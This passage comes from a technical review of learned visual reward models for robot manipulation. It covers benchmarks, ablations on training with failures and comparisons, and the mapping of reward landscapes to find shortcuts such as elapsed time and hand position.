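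For 22 videos that never showed the task, the result depended on the question. When the general vision-language models received two frames and had to choose whether the task had advanced or gone backwards, with no option for "unchanged" or "cannot tell", six of the seven chose an advance in 55% to 99% of cases. When the same models received the whole video and could repeat a score, their estimates stayed nearly constant, rising in at most 7.2% of cases. The forced choice probably explains much of the false progress, but not the results for Flora-Rewarder, VLAC-Cut and SOLE-R1, which reported rises in 60% to 66% of cases although they weren't limited to two answers.

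None of the tested models had a way to report that the view was insufficient. Extra cameras helped some of them. On attempts filmed by three cameras, the four Robo-Dopamine models gained 0.072 to 0.101 in Macro-F1, and they did better with a reduced main view and two other cameras than with a sufficient view alone. Part of the gain may come from using these models as designed, because the single-camera test had to use the same picture for all three camera inputs.

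### Elapsed time and task state

In 131 attempts, the robot lost progress at some point or failed to finish the task, so task state did not always advance with elapsed time. For each of these attempts, Liang and colleagues calculated how closely a model's scores followed elapsed time and how closely they followed task state. For 17 of the 27 models, the scores followed elapsed time more closely on most of the attempts. This happened on 75% of attempts for Robometer, 69% or 70% for RoboReward, PRIMO-R1, Flora-Rewarder and Claude Haiku 5.5, and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

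However, the median difference between the two correlations was small, at most 0.05 for every model. Elapsed time and task state are still closely related in many of these videos, so a slightly higher correlation with time doesn't prove that a model counts frames. The scores could also follow the arm's motion, which usually continues until the end of the video.

VOC still gives some indication of how well a model detects falls. Among the general vision-language models, its rank correlation with F1 for falls was 0.71, but among the specialised models it was only 0.38. In 52 of 153 pairs of specialised models, the one with the higher VOC was worse at detecting falls, so choosing between them by VOC would often favour the model less sensitive to setbacks.

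### Mistakes that the robot corrects

ReSTEP, a dataset by Wang and colleagues, focuses on attempts in which the robot makes a mistake, recovers and then succeeds. It has 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours in total, of one type of robot doing two tasks. In one, the robot turns and pushes parcels. In the other, it picks up medicine bottles, holds their codes up to a camera and places them in a basket. Annotators marked the frames in which the robot closed its gripper on nothing or dropped something.

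The progress label rises through each stage of the task and falls during a mistake. It never falls faster than it was rising before the mistake, even if dropping a bottle immediately sets the robot back to the start of the task. The label therefore approximates the task state, though more closely than elapsed time does.

Wang and colleagues trained two models on these labels, their own REMORA and an earlier method called SARM. REMORA keeps a running memory of what the cameras have shown. It also assigns a probability to each possible level of progress and selects a likely one close to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, its average error was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for SARM. SARM ranked the frames by progress more accurately, with a correlation of 0.978 against 0.959. In a plotted example, REMORA's estimates followed a mistake and the recovery more closely than SARM's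 did.

These averages are a poor measure of how well a model handles mistakes, because mistakes occupy only about 3% of the labelled frames in the bottle task and less than 0.1% in the parcel task. A model could miss every mistake and still have a low average error. Only 26 of the 316 test recordings contain a mistake, and every recording ends in success. ReSTEP can test whether a progress estimate falls and recovers, but not whether a model gives a high final score to a failed attempt.

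### Where final scores work well

Some uses of a reward model need only a score for the whole attempt, such as choosing the best of several attempts or keeping only the good recordings. Liang and colleagues found that the best models did both well.

A test on 28 tasks measured how often the attempt with the highest final score was also the most complete one. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the most complete attempt 85% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 82%, and Flora-Rewarder and Jev 1.14 75% each. TOPReward was right 38% of the time, below the 44% expected from random choice.

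They also ranked the attempts by final score and kept the top tenth. With Robometer, every attempt they kept was a full success. RoboReward's selection was 93% successes, Flora-Rewarder's 90% and GPT-6.1 Sol's 87%, compared with 47% for a random selection. Filtering is an easier test than spotting every false positive, because a failure is kept only if it scores higher than most of the successes. RoboReward can therefore be a good filter even though its score barely changes when a robot loses progress.

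Lee and colleagues also assess whole attempts in RoboRewardBench, which contains 2,831 recordings of 14 types of robot. A model grades each attempt from 1 to 5, and people checked the reference grade for every attempt. 1,000 of the attempts are natural successes and failures from RoboArena, a project in which people evaluate robot policies. The rest come from Open X-Embodiment's successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues had to construct failures from them.

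Failed and partly successful examples can be made from videos of successes in two ways, by changing the instruction or by cutting the video short. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot, and a partial success if it is to put the pepper on a shelf. Changed instructions are a good test of whether a model's score depends on the requested task, because the robot moves just as it does in a success. Neither method produces a video of a robot missing a handle and then pulling, so evidence on that kind of near-miss has to come from RoboArena.

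The measure is the average difference between the model's grade and the correct one. Lower is better.

| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

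RoboReward, which is built on Qwen3-VL, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 were both trained on robot data. The other models in the table are general-purpose. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models in all, and the worst had an error of 1.607. The general-purpose models date from 2025, so these scores don't apply to the newer ones in RRM-Bench-1K.

RoboReward has an advantage because the same procedure constructed the failures in its training data and in the benchmark, although the task descriptions did not overlap. On RoboArena, the error of its 8B version was only 0.079 lower than that of Qwen3-VL 8B, compared with 0.227 lower overall. The overall error is an average over the benchmark's many subsets, so RoboArena has a weight of only about 5%, even though it supplies more than a third of the recordings.

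The average error also doesn't distinguish grades that are too high from grades that are too low. A model that gave a 5 to a complete failure in one attempt out of six, and graded the rest correctly, would have an error of 0.67, the same as a model that was off by one grade in two attempts out of three. The first model could do much more damage when used as a reward.

Accuracy also varied widely between subsets. GPT-5 had an error of 0.283 on one set of recordings and 1.366 on another, so a good average doesn't guarantee that a model will work with a particular robot and camera.

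### Attempts that human evaluators reject

RoboArena's evaluators also compare attempts at the same task and explain which is better. An attempt can reach its goal and still lose the comparison because the robot knocked something over on the way. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, used these judgements to test three reward models. They trained ReWiND on successful robot demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment and on altered versions that stood in for failures. For GVL, they used GPT-5 without reward training. The third was Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model its developers had fine-tuned to estimate progress.

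For each attempt, Tian and colleagues added up the model's rewards over all frames. They counted how often the model put two attempts in the same order as the human evaluator. Random guessing would match the evaluator half the time.

The models agreed with the evaluators on 72% to 77% of comparisons for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s, in percent, for pouring and for turning objects to a new position. It was between 52% and 62% for tasks with tools, such as wiping a whiteboard.

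Tian and colleagues conclude that the models systematically over-reward behaviour that people would reject. The percentages alone don't establish this, because a model can also misrank two attempts by scoring the better one too low. Summing rewards may also favour longer attempts if a model gives each frame a positive progress score. The conclusion depends more on the plotted examples.

In one example, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave the attempt high rewards. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup towards a plate and spilled some outside it. The rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising as the nuts spilled. Both attempts looked like progress, and the robot did part of each task, so some reward was reasonable, but the collision and the spill should have reduced it.

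Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of failures in the training data, and tested this by adding examples of failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures hardly helped. Adding videos of the failures improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. Adding a reward for every frame of the failed attempts improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. With these rewards in its prompt, GVL sharply lowered its score when a robot dropped a wiper, which it had not done with only descriptions and videos.

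Tian and colleagues used GVL, not people, to produce the frame-by-frame rewards. They ran it ten times on a pair of attempts, kept a set of rewards that agreed with the human preference, and used the rewards for the worse attempt as the example. All the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain could be smaller on a new task.

Learned rewards may also disagree with people because video leaves out force, touch and sound. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge these attempts without feeling what the robot's gripper touches. That is convincing for a visible collision or spill, but less so for a weak grip or an object about to slip, where a camera may not show the problem until the attempt has failed.

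## Training comparisons of data, labels and inputs

Tian and colleagues tested the value of failures by adding them to a prompt. A more direct test is an ablation, in which researchers retrain a model after changing only one choice, such as whether its data include failures. Comparing two finished reward models gives weaker evidence because they usually differ in data, labels, inputs and network.

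Ablations that remove failures from the training data have two weaknesses. They also make the training set smaller, and a test built from the same kinds of failure favours the model that trained on them.

### Altered instructions and clipped videos

RoboReward's training data and benchmark both draw on successful demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment and naturally occurring successes and failures from RoboArena. For both, Lee and colleagues constructed failures from the demonstrations by altering instructions and clipping videos. To alter the instructions, they used a vision-language model to describe the video and a language model to propose new commands. An automatic check discarded examples whose grade didn't fit a written rubric.

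The table compares the smaller version of RoboReward, with 4 billion parameters, after training on each of three data mixtures. The last row shows the model before any reward training. Errors are average differences from the correct grade on RoboRewardBench.

| Training data | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
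| No clipped videos or altered instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| None (Qwen3-VL 4B) | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Without the constructed failures, reward training made the model worse overall. In that training mixture, every Open X-Embodiment video had a grade of 5, and all the failures came from RoboArena's single robot platform. A model could fit most of this data by recognising the platform and giving a 5 to any other robot. Lee and colleagues attribute the result to RoboArena's narrow coverage. Their explanation is compatible with this shortcut, but they did not test for it directly.

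On RoboArena, the three mixtures performed almost equally well. The constructed failures therefore didn't measurably improve performance on natural failures, at least for a model that had already trained on natural failures from the same platform. Even the smallest mixture includes RoboArena's failures, so the experiment has no success-only condition and can't show whether constructed failures would help a model that had not trained on natural ones.

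If the same images appear with an original and an altered instruction, and each has a different grade, a model that ignores the instruction must get at least one grade wrong. This discourages the model from giving a high score to any competent-looking motion, and it should help with wrong-object failures. However, altering instructions adds no new images, so it can't supply examples of a missed handle.

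Clipping teaches the model that the right scene and the right instruction are not enough if the robot stops early. But the arm stops early too, so its position can still match the label exactly. If the drawer clip from the earlier example ended at its third frame, the hand and the label would both be at 0.5. A clipped video of a correct placement also never shows the object in the wrong place.

### Comparisons between attempts

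Progress labels for a failed attempt are hard to write, because somebody has to decide how much progress remained after each mistake. Judging which of two attempts was better is much easier. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built their reward model, Robometer, around such comparisons.

During training, Robometer receives an instruction and two videos and estimates which video fulfils the instruction better. If it assigns a probability q to the correct answer, the loss is −log q, which is 0.69 for a guess of 50% and 0.11 for 90%. The pairs come from three sources:

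- two attempts at the same task with different outcomes
- two videos of different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction
- a successful video and a copy in which part of the action runs backwards

Robometer also learns time-based progress labels from the successful demonstrations. In the mismatched pairs, the video of the wrong task has a progress label of 0 throughout.

For the main ablation, the team trained three models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks. The first learned from 1,709 successful demonstrations with progress labels only. The second also learned from comparisons, but had no failed attempts, and the third had comparisons and 1,929 failed attempts. The team tested all three on tasks outside the training set. They then repeated the ablation with Robometer's full training collection and tested on 976 new recordings from three institutions. "Gap" is the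 average final reward of successes minus that of failures, and τ measures how well the model ranks attempts, as in the benchmark results above.

| Training | LIBERO: VOC | τ | Gap | New recordings: VOC | τ | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress labels only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

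The results on the new recordings are the clearest evidence that training only on successes with time labels produces false positives. The first model had a VOC of 0.93, but its final reward was only 0.08 higher for successes than for failures. Training on comparisons tripled this gap, and adding failed attempts widened it further, while VOC hardly changed.

Some of the last improvement may come from having more data, since the failed attempts more than doubled the LIBERO training set. However, the comparisons improved the ranking even without the failed attempts.

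Comparing a success with a near-miss penalises any rule that scores the two alike, such as one that follows the hand to its final position. But the model could learn another shortcut. Many of the failed attempts in Robometer's data come from automated policies, whereas the successes include expert demonstrations. If the policies and experts move differently, a model could pick the better video by the style of movement. A comparison also labels each attempt only as a whole, so it doesn't show when an attempt went wrong.

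Having failures in the training data does not guarantee a large gap either. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained the original Qwen3-VL 4B model on RoboFAC, a dataset of about 11,000 robot successes and failures. Its VOC reached 0.727, but its gap was only 0.008. Robometer's gap on the same data was 0.141 before training on it and 0.302 afterwards. The difference could come from any part of Robometer's earlier training.

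In another experiment, the team trained Robometer on RoboReward's data. This version ranked the new recordings with a τ of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B. Both models are built on Qwen3-VL 4B and were trained on the same recordings, so this is a closer comparison than most, but they differ in their losses, constructed failures and form of scores.

### Failures sorted by type

Adapt2Reward, one of the methods in Liang and colleagues' survey, trains on human videos and on videos of robots succeeding and failing. It sorts each task's failures into clusters and learns a failure prompt, a short sequence of adjustable inputs to the model, for each cluster. In one cluster for closing a drawer, the robots moved around without touching the drawer. In another they closed it and then reopened it, and in a third they lined up with it but never closed it.

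The third cluster consists of near-misses, and a separate prompt could help the model tell them from successes. But the clusters depend on what the model already distinguishes, so if it can't tell a firm grip from a missed one, clustering won't separate them.

In simulation, the average success rate on new tasks was 69% with two-element prompts, compared with 61% with one element and 63% with four. This comparison varied only the length of the prompts, so it does not measure the benefit of the failures themselves.

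### Failures made in a simulator

In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) object that relabelled and shortened successes contain no physical failures. They make failures by disturbing a simulated robot at a chosen stage of a pick-and-place task. For a missed grasp, they shift the gripper's target so that the gripper closes on air. For a drop, they rotate the gripper at random while it carries the object. For a collision, they switch off the planner's collision avoidance.

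Their labels cover every frame. In a missed grasp, the label rises until the gripper closes and then decays. If the robot recovers from a collision, the label dips and climbs again. The full dataset has 27,000 episodes, including real successes and failures from DROID.

When Fang and colleagues removed all failures, both real and synthetic, from training, the average error rose from 0.081 to 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because both kinds were removed, the result doesn't show what the synthetic failures contribute. The size of the increase is also hard to interpret, because the test labels fall after a mistake by the same rule as the training labels, and a model trained without failures could not learn that rule.

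The missed grasps address the shortcut in the drawer example, because the arm completes part of its usual motion while the label decreases. But synthetic failures can contain artefacts of how they were made. If every simulated drop follows a random twist of the wrist, a model can lower its score at the twist without detecting that the object has fallen. It might then miss a cup that slips out of a steady gripper. The decaying labels also make elapsed time a usable cue again. After a missed grasp, the object may lie still while its label keeps decreasing, so a model could learn to count the frames since the mistake.

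### Rewound videos

ReWiND simulates setbacks by playing part of a successful video backwards and lowering the labels to match. If the five-frame drawer clip runs forward and then returns to its third frame, the labels are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. A model can no longer fit the labels by counting frames, because the count keeps rising while the labels fall.

Rewinding removes elapsed time as a shortcut, but the hand also retraces its path, so its position still matches every label.

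A video of a robot lifting a cup, played backwards, also looks different from a real drop. In the reversed video, the gripper lowers the cup to the table and opens around it. In a real drop, the cup falls and the empty gripper stays in the air. A model trained on rewound video may therefore learn that reversed motion means lost progress and fail to react when the object moves on its own. It could also detect the reversal from unrelated cues, as the arrow-of-time network did with camera movements.

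Robometer uses rewound videos too, but the ablation above added all its comparisons at once, so it can't show how much rewinding contributed.

### One attempt under two labelling schemes

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses real setbacks without assigning a progress value to each frame. Its labels are relations between moments, such as "less progress here than before the drop". In one example, a robot drops a cup while carrying it to a shelf. The frames and numbers below are invented for illustration, and in this version the robot recovers and succeeds.

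| Frame | What has happened | Time label | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The arm is at the start | 0 | None |
| 1 | The gripper holds the cup | 0.2 | None |
| 2 | The cup is in the air | 0.4 | Reference before the drop |
| 3 | The cup is back on the table | 0.6 | Must score below frames 2 and 4 |
| 4 | The cup is in the air again | 0.8 | Recovery |
| 5 | The cup is on the shelf | 1 | None |

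The schemes conflict at frame 3. The time label increases from 0.4 to 0.6 despite the drop, while the relation requires a decrease. Time labels also give frames 2 and 4 very different values, although the cup is in the same position in both. The relation allows those two scores to be equal but doesn't require it.

Under Nie and colleagues' scheme, none of the six frames receives a time label. Only successful attempts without marked setbacks do, and they set the overall scale. The loss for frame 3 is

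loss = max(0, p₃ − min(p₂, p₄) + m)²

where p is the model's score for a frame and m is a margin. Suppose the model has learned the time labels exactly and the margin is 0.1. The loss is then (0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1)², or 0.09, and it reaches zero once the score for frame 3 falls to 0.3.

Nie and colleagues count a failed attempt as lost progress only if the robot had already grasped the object. If an attempt makes no further progress, the training loss penalises the reward model for scoring later frames above a reference frame. The missed microwave handle needs this penalty because the robot never had a grip to lose.

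The method depends on people or models finding these moments. GPT-5.6 Sol marked the events first, and people then labelled the recordings without seeing its answers. Their labels matched the model's on the main type of event in 88% of 8,146 RoboArena recordings.

### Relations compared with time labels and preferences

Nie and colleagues tested the relations in a controlled ablation. Every model started from the same checkpoint, which had learned time labels from successful LIBERO attempts. They continued its training under different schemes, then used each resulting reward to train policies on four simulated tasks. They measured the average success rate throughout policy training, which reflects both how quickly the policies learned and how well they performed at the end.

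Training with time labels alone gave an average of 19.6%. Adding preferences between whole attempts gave 19.4%, and adding relations between moments gave 36.7%. Both additions used the same pool of extra recordings. When Nie and colleagues kept the mixture of recordings but switched off the relation loss, the result was 19.1%, so the improvement came from the relations and not just from the extra recordings.

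Training on relations alone did worse on all four tasks than training on relations and time labels together. The model trained on relations alone satisfied the most relations on held-out attempts, 59%, but its scores within an attempt had an average range of only 0.002, compared with 0.51 when time labels were added. A reward based on score changes that small gives the robot almost no guidance.

The combined model satisfied only 54% of the relations on 46 attempts in which the robot lost progress and didn't recover it, compared with 42% for time labels alone. Relations therefore reduce the error but leave much of it. They also cover only events that annotators can see and mark, so they don't correct the reward for a weak grip that looks firm.

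Preferences helped in the Robometer ablation but not in Nie and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the two used different measures. In Robometer, they improved the ranking of attempts by their final scores. Nie and colleagues trained policies with a reward for each change in progress, and a preference between whole attempts doesn't specify when those changes occur. However, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also trained policies on two LIBERO tasks, and the policies learned faster with their full model than with the versions without failures or comparisons. The value of preferences may depend on how they are combined with the other losses.

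A further comparison tested a stage of training on real robot attempts, including failures. With an average of 20 recordings per task for later adaptation, this stage raised success, averaged over policy training, from 29.7% to 33.1%. With four recordings, the stage raised it from 27.2% to 31.3%. The stage added data and training time, so these smaller gains can't be attributed to the relations alone.

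### Correcting the reward on the robot's own attempts

The methods so far collect or construct failures in advance. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, instead correct the reward while the robot practises. Their model receives an initial image, the current image and a goal image, and estimates the current frame's position between the other two:

label = (j − i) / (g − i)

Here i, j and g are the numbers of the three frames. For example, frame 30 in a stretch from frame 10 to frame 50 has a label of 0.5. The model also estimates its own uncertainty, and high uncertainty lowers the reward.

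The correction, called push-back, takes frames from the robot's own attempts and sets their target to 0.9 times the model's current estimate. A frame with an estimate of 0.8 gets a target of 0.72. On their own, ten of these corrections would lower the estimate to about 0.28, but training also continues on the successful demonstrations, which keeps estimates high for frames that resemble them.

In principle, push-back can work against any appearance cue that the robot exploits. If the robot learns to hover at a handle because hovering earns reward, training then lowers the scores of images from those attempts. But push-back also lowers the scores of successful attempts, because it doesn't check whether an attempt succeeded. It may also work poorly on near-misses that closely resemble the demonstrations, because one part of the training raises the scores of such images while the other lowers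 them.

Ayalew and colleagues ran the ablation on six simulated tasks from Meta-World, with five runs each, using rewards trained on simulated demonstrations. Push-back helped considerably on several tasks, most clearly on opening a door and using a hammer. On the task of reaching for a position, performance peaked early and then declined, more so with push-back. They suspect push-back was penalising a robot that had already learned the task.

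They also trained a version without push-back on about 1.29 million frames of human kitchen video from EPIC-KITCHENS. In some training examples, they replaced the current image with a frame from another video and set the target to −1. This teaches the model to reject unrelated images, though it can often do so by recognising that the kitchen is different.

On a real robot, Ayalew and colleagues compared this model's rewards with those of VIP and R3M, which also learned from human video. In the failed attempts to open a drawer, the robot missed the handle by a few centimetres. Their model's rewards separated these failures from the successes more clearly than those of VIP or R3M, starting at about the point where the robot went off course.

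That is encouraging for rewards trained on human video, but it compares whole systems that differ in their training videos, labels, networks and inputs. This model also scores the progress reached so far, while VIP scores the change at each step, and a gap in accumulated progress stays visible for longer than a gap in step-by-step changes. The arm may also have been in a different place after the miss, so the drawer need not have caused all of the difference.

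### Keeping elapsed time out of the input

Other methods leave the labels unchanged and make time harder to infer from the input. A transformer normally receives a code for each frame's place in the sequence, but Liang and colleagues note that ReWiND's transformer receives one only for the first frame.

Restricting the position codes blocks the most direct way to count frames, but the images also contain clues about how far the video has progressed. In a successful demonstration, an arm near its final position usually means that the video is nearly over. The restriction does not separate the arm's position from the task state.

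GVL uses a general vision-language model to estimate progress for frames in shuffled order. If the frames arrived in order, the model could produce rising estimates without looking at them. After shuffling, it has to find a visible difference between early and late frames. That difference could be an open drawer, but it could equally be the position of the hand. Shuffling may also make it harder to recognise events that depend on order, such as a gripper closing on nothing and then pulling away.

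Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues report figures for these two methods from comparisons of whole systems. On their new recordings, GVL with GPT-5 mini had a VOC of 0.21 and a τ of 0.19. The low VOC is not surprising, because the model can't use the order of the frames, so it doesn't show that shuffling does harm. The ReWiND network, retrained on Robometer's data, had a VOC of 0.51 and a τ of 0.01. Its lack of Robometer's pre-trained vision-language model is a more likely reason for the poor result than the missing position codes.

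Robometer limits the use of time in another way. It takes eight frames from every video, regardless of length, so that the longer of two attempts doesn't look better just because it has more frames. When Robometer scores an attempt in progress, those frames always include the first and the current one.

Removing all history would prevent frame counting, but it would also remove evidence of what had happened. Fang and colleagues compared different amounts of history in DenseReward. The average error was 0.096 with the current image alone, 0.088 with one earlier frame, 0.081 with two and 0.086 with three. The comparison doesn't show whether the model used the earlier frames to follow the object or to estimate the time.

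Changing the input can also remove some of the arm's influence on the reward. Verghese and Atkeson's object-motion reward removes more of it than shuffling or using fewer position codes could.

### Matching an attempt to one reference video

*RARM* describes a reward that compares a robot's recent movement with a single successful demonstration. The underlying model learns from general-purpose video, without robot-specific data, to judge whether two five-frame clips come from the same part of a video. Training treats reversed clips as mismatches, so the model's judgment depends on the direction of movement.

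To compute a reward, the method finds the reference clip that best matches the robot's latest clip. If the match exceeds a confidence threshold and the reference clip's position in the demonstration is later than any accepted before, that position becomes the new progress estimate and the robot receives a reward of 1. Otherwise, it receives 0.

Suppose the robot's estimated progress is 0.5 and its latest clip best matches the demonstration at 0.6. If the match is confident, the robot earns a reward once. If it then hovers in the same place, it earns nothing more. If it fumbles and no longer resembles any part of the demonstration, the estimate does not change.

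This matching doesn't depend on elapsed time, because a slow attempt can match the same reference clip later. It also limits the reward for a static view that happens to resemble success. But the reward still depends on appearance. If a robot misses a handle by a centimetre and continues with the right motion, match confidence may stay high to the end. The reward is also never negative, so a robot that drops an object keeps the reward it has already earned. *RARM* acknowledges that small differences in contact or grip can be hard to see, and that repeated movements are a problem because similar views occur at several stages.

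The ablations ran on one LIBERO task and one Meta-World task, with five runs per version. Policies learned less well when the researchers removed the confidence threshold, made it too strict, or removed the parts of the network that compare clips and process their order. A separate version rewarded similarity directly and did worse than the full method across nine tasks. These results support using the design to reward policies during training, but success rates don't show which false positives the threshold prevented.

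The researchers also compared a failed and a successful cloth-folding attempt from one plotted pair. For each model, they assigned a reward of 1 whenever its progress estimate reached a new maximum, then divided the failed attempt's total by the successful one's. The ratio was 0.50 with the confidence threshold and about 1.89 without it, so the failure earned nearly twice as much as the success when uncertain matches counted. The ratio was 0.82 for VIP, 0.88 for Robometer and 0.97 for GVL.

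The threshold mattered in this example, but two attempts are too few to establish a general rate. Counting new maxima also ignores how far an estimate rises. A model whose estimate rises in many tiny steps on a failure and in one large step to the maximum on a success could have a bad ratio even if its final scores were right.

### Larger models

More parameters might help a model detect small details, but they don't change what its labels train it to reward. Liang and colleagues found that larger checkpoints of the same series scored similarly to smaller ones on their survey's benchmark.

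The RoboReward results are more mixed. On Lee and colleagues' benchmark, the 8B version's overall error was 0.18 lower than the 4B version's. This gain is substantial but much smaller than the 0.605 difference that the constructed failures made at the 4B size. On RoboArena's natural attempts, the 8B version's error was only about 0.04 lower.

The advantage disappeared on Robometer's new recordings, where both sizes had a VOC of 0.88 and the larger model ranked attempts slightly worse (τ of 0.47 against 0.50). Size therefore seems to help with some kinds of grading, but these results give little reason to expect it to remove a shortcut.

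### Which results involve human video

Most of the ablations used robot data, although several of the finished models also learned from people.

| Choice tested | Training video in the ablation |
| --- | --- |
| Altered instructions and clipping | Robot recordings |
| Comparisons and failed attempts in Robometer | Simulated robots; then mostly robot recordings with some human video |
| Length of Adapt2Reward's failure prompts | Human and robot video |
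| Removing failures from DenseReward | Simulated and real robots |
| Relations between moments | Simulated robots |
| Push-back | Simulated robots |
| RARM's confidence threshold | General-purpose video |

None of these ablations adds failures to the training data of a reward learned only from human video, or replaces its time labels while keeping the same videos. The closest controlled result comes from Chang and colleagues, who changed the input by removing the hand from kitchen videos. The case for adding failures to the training data of VIP and similar models therefore relies on the training objective and on results from robot-trained models.

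A model trained on successful human videos and only failed robot attempts could learn another shortcut, telling success from failure by whether the video shows a hand or a gripper. Adapt2Reward includes successful robot videos as well as failed ones, so the gripper alone doesn't reveal the outcome. Adding human failures instead, such as people missing handles or dropping cups, would also avoid the problem and would allow a direct test of success-only training on human video.

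## The reward mapped over states

A reward landscape is the reward plotted as a surface over possible states, with peaks where the score is high and plateaus where it barely changes. To map one for the drawer task, an engineer chooses a grid of hand positions and drawer openings and renders an image of every combination in a simulator. With a real robot, someone has to move the arm and the drawer and take photographs. The reward model then scores the images, and the engineer compares the scores with the true drawer openings.

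VIP rewards changes in S, the negative distance to the goal image, so S is the quantity to map. The reward for a movement is the height of the surface at its end minus the height at its start. Models that take a series of frames are harder to map because the score for an arrangement can depend on what came before it, so the engineer also has to choose a route to each point.

A map can vary only a few quantities, and the choice of quantities limits which errors it can reveal. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Disentanglement-based Reachability Planning* (2023) maps how easily a robot can push an object from one place on a table to another. The object's position varies evenly over the table, while the gripper stays close to the object. Mapping a learned visual reward this way would not show whether the reward tracked the object or the gripper.

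*SLOPE* (2026), which describes a method for learning from rare rewards, instead maps the states that agents visited during training. A statistical technique compresses each state into two numbers, which are used as the axes. On this map, the reward of an earlier method, TD-MPC2, is almost flat, so it gave little guidance. But the axes have no simple physical meaning, and the map leaves out successful states because their very high predicted rewards would distort the plot. The map can therefore show a plateau, but not whether the reward peaks in the right place.

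*Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (2023) checks whether each of 160 learned rewards in simulated mazes peaks within one grid cell of the true goal. A reward can pass this test and still mislead a robot on the way to the goal. *From Language to Goals* (2019) maps rewards for instructions in a simulated house and finds small artefacts in many of them. The paper suggests that an agent can get stuck at one of these artefacts and never find the larger reward at the goal.

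### The drawer example as a surface

The reward curve for one successful video covers a single line across the surface. In the five-frame drawer clip, the line runs from a shut drawer with the hand at the start of its path to an open drawer with the hand at the end. It does not include states where the hand has finished its motion but the drawer is still shut, or where the drawer is open but the hand is back at the start.

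The earlier fits gave two rules. The success-only rule was h, the hand's position, and the rule fitted with a failed clip was about 0.16h + 0.92d, where d is the drawer's opening. Their scores at the four corners of the surface are:

| Hand, h | Drawer, d | Success-only rule | Rule fitted with a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.08 |

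The success-only surface varies only with the hand's position, so it peaks along the whole edge where the hand has finished its path, however far the drawer is open. An open drawer also earns no reward once the hand has returned. If the reward is the change in score, a robot that opens the drawer and withdraws its hand gains 1 and then loses it. With the second rule, the robot keeps 0.92 of the 1.08 it gained.

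Along the successful clip, the success-only score correlates at 0.88 with the drawer's opening. Over the four corners, its correlation is 0, compared with 0.98 for the second rule.

### Four distortions

The division into four distortions below is new here, not an established classification. A real surface could have several of them at once.

A false peak can occur where the hand matches its pose in the goal image but the object hasn't changed. The arm makes up much of the picture, so the scene still resembles the goal. The robot that skipped the grasp when folding a cloth behaved as if it had found such a peak. If the hand has finished its path but the drawer is still shut, the robot has to leave the peak and return to the handle before it can try again. Under the success-only rule, returning lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, and a successful second pull only brings it back to 1, so the retry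 earns no net reward. Under the second rule, it earns a net reward of 0.92.

Hand proximity can make the reward rise along the entire path that hands follow in the training videos. The rise up to the handle is useful because it draws the robot to the drawer. Beyond the handle, the reward should rise only if the drawer moves too. An engineer can test this by scoring a row of images in which the hand moves from the handle to the end of the pull while the drawer stays shut. If the robot can turn its camera, the map needs another axis for viewing direction, since looking towards the drawer might also raise the reward.

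The reward can plateau where the object's change is too small for the model to detect. A drawer five centimetres open may look almost the same to the model as one ten centimetres open, especially if the arm hides part of it. The robot then gets no reward for the rest of the pull and may stop early. Moving the camera closer might remove the plateau.

Finally, the reward surface may not drop where the robot undoes its own result. The model is probably relying on elapsed time, which keeps increasing when an open drawer slides shut. To find this distortion in a model that takes a series of frames, the engineer has to score the shut drawer twice, before the robot opens it and after it has closed again. The benchmark tests of lost progress check for the same fault within individual videos. A model that scores single images can't track elapsed time, so it can miss the drop only if it gives open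 and shut drawers similar scores.

### Published maps of simple control tasks

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) plots rewards from CLIP for two standard control tasks. CLIP is an image-language model, so these plots do not show a reward trained on human video. The reward was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the rendered image and of a sentence describing the goal.

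In CartPole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, the reward peaked when the pole was upright, and the reward curve was well shaped around that point. In MountainCar, where a car has to reach the top of a hill, the reward peaked in roughly the right place with the game's plain graphics, but the rest of the curve was poorly shaped. When Rocamonde and colleagues added realistic textures to the car and the mountain and also adjusted the reward formula, the curve rose towards the goal much as the hill does.

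The adjustment uses a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot" for the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling":

R = 1 − ½‖α·proj(s) + (1 − α)·s − g‖²

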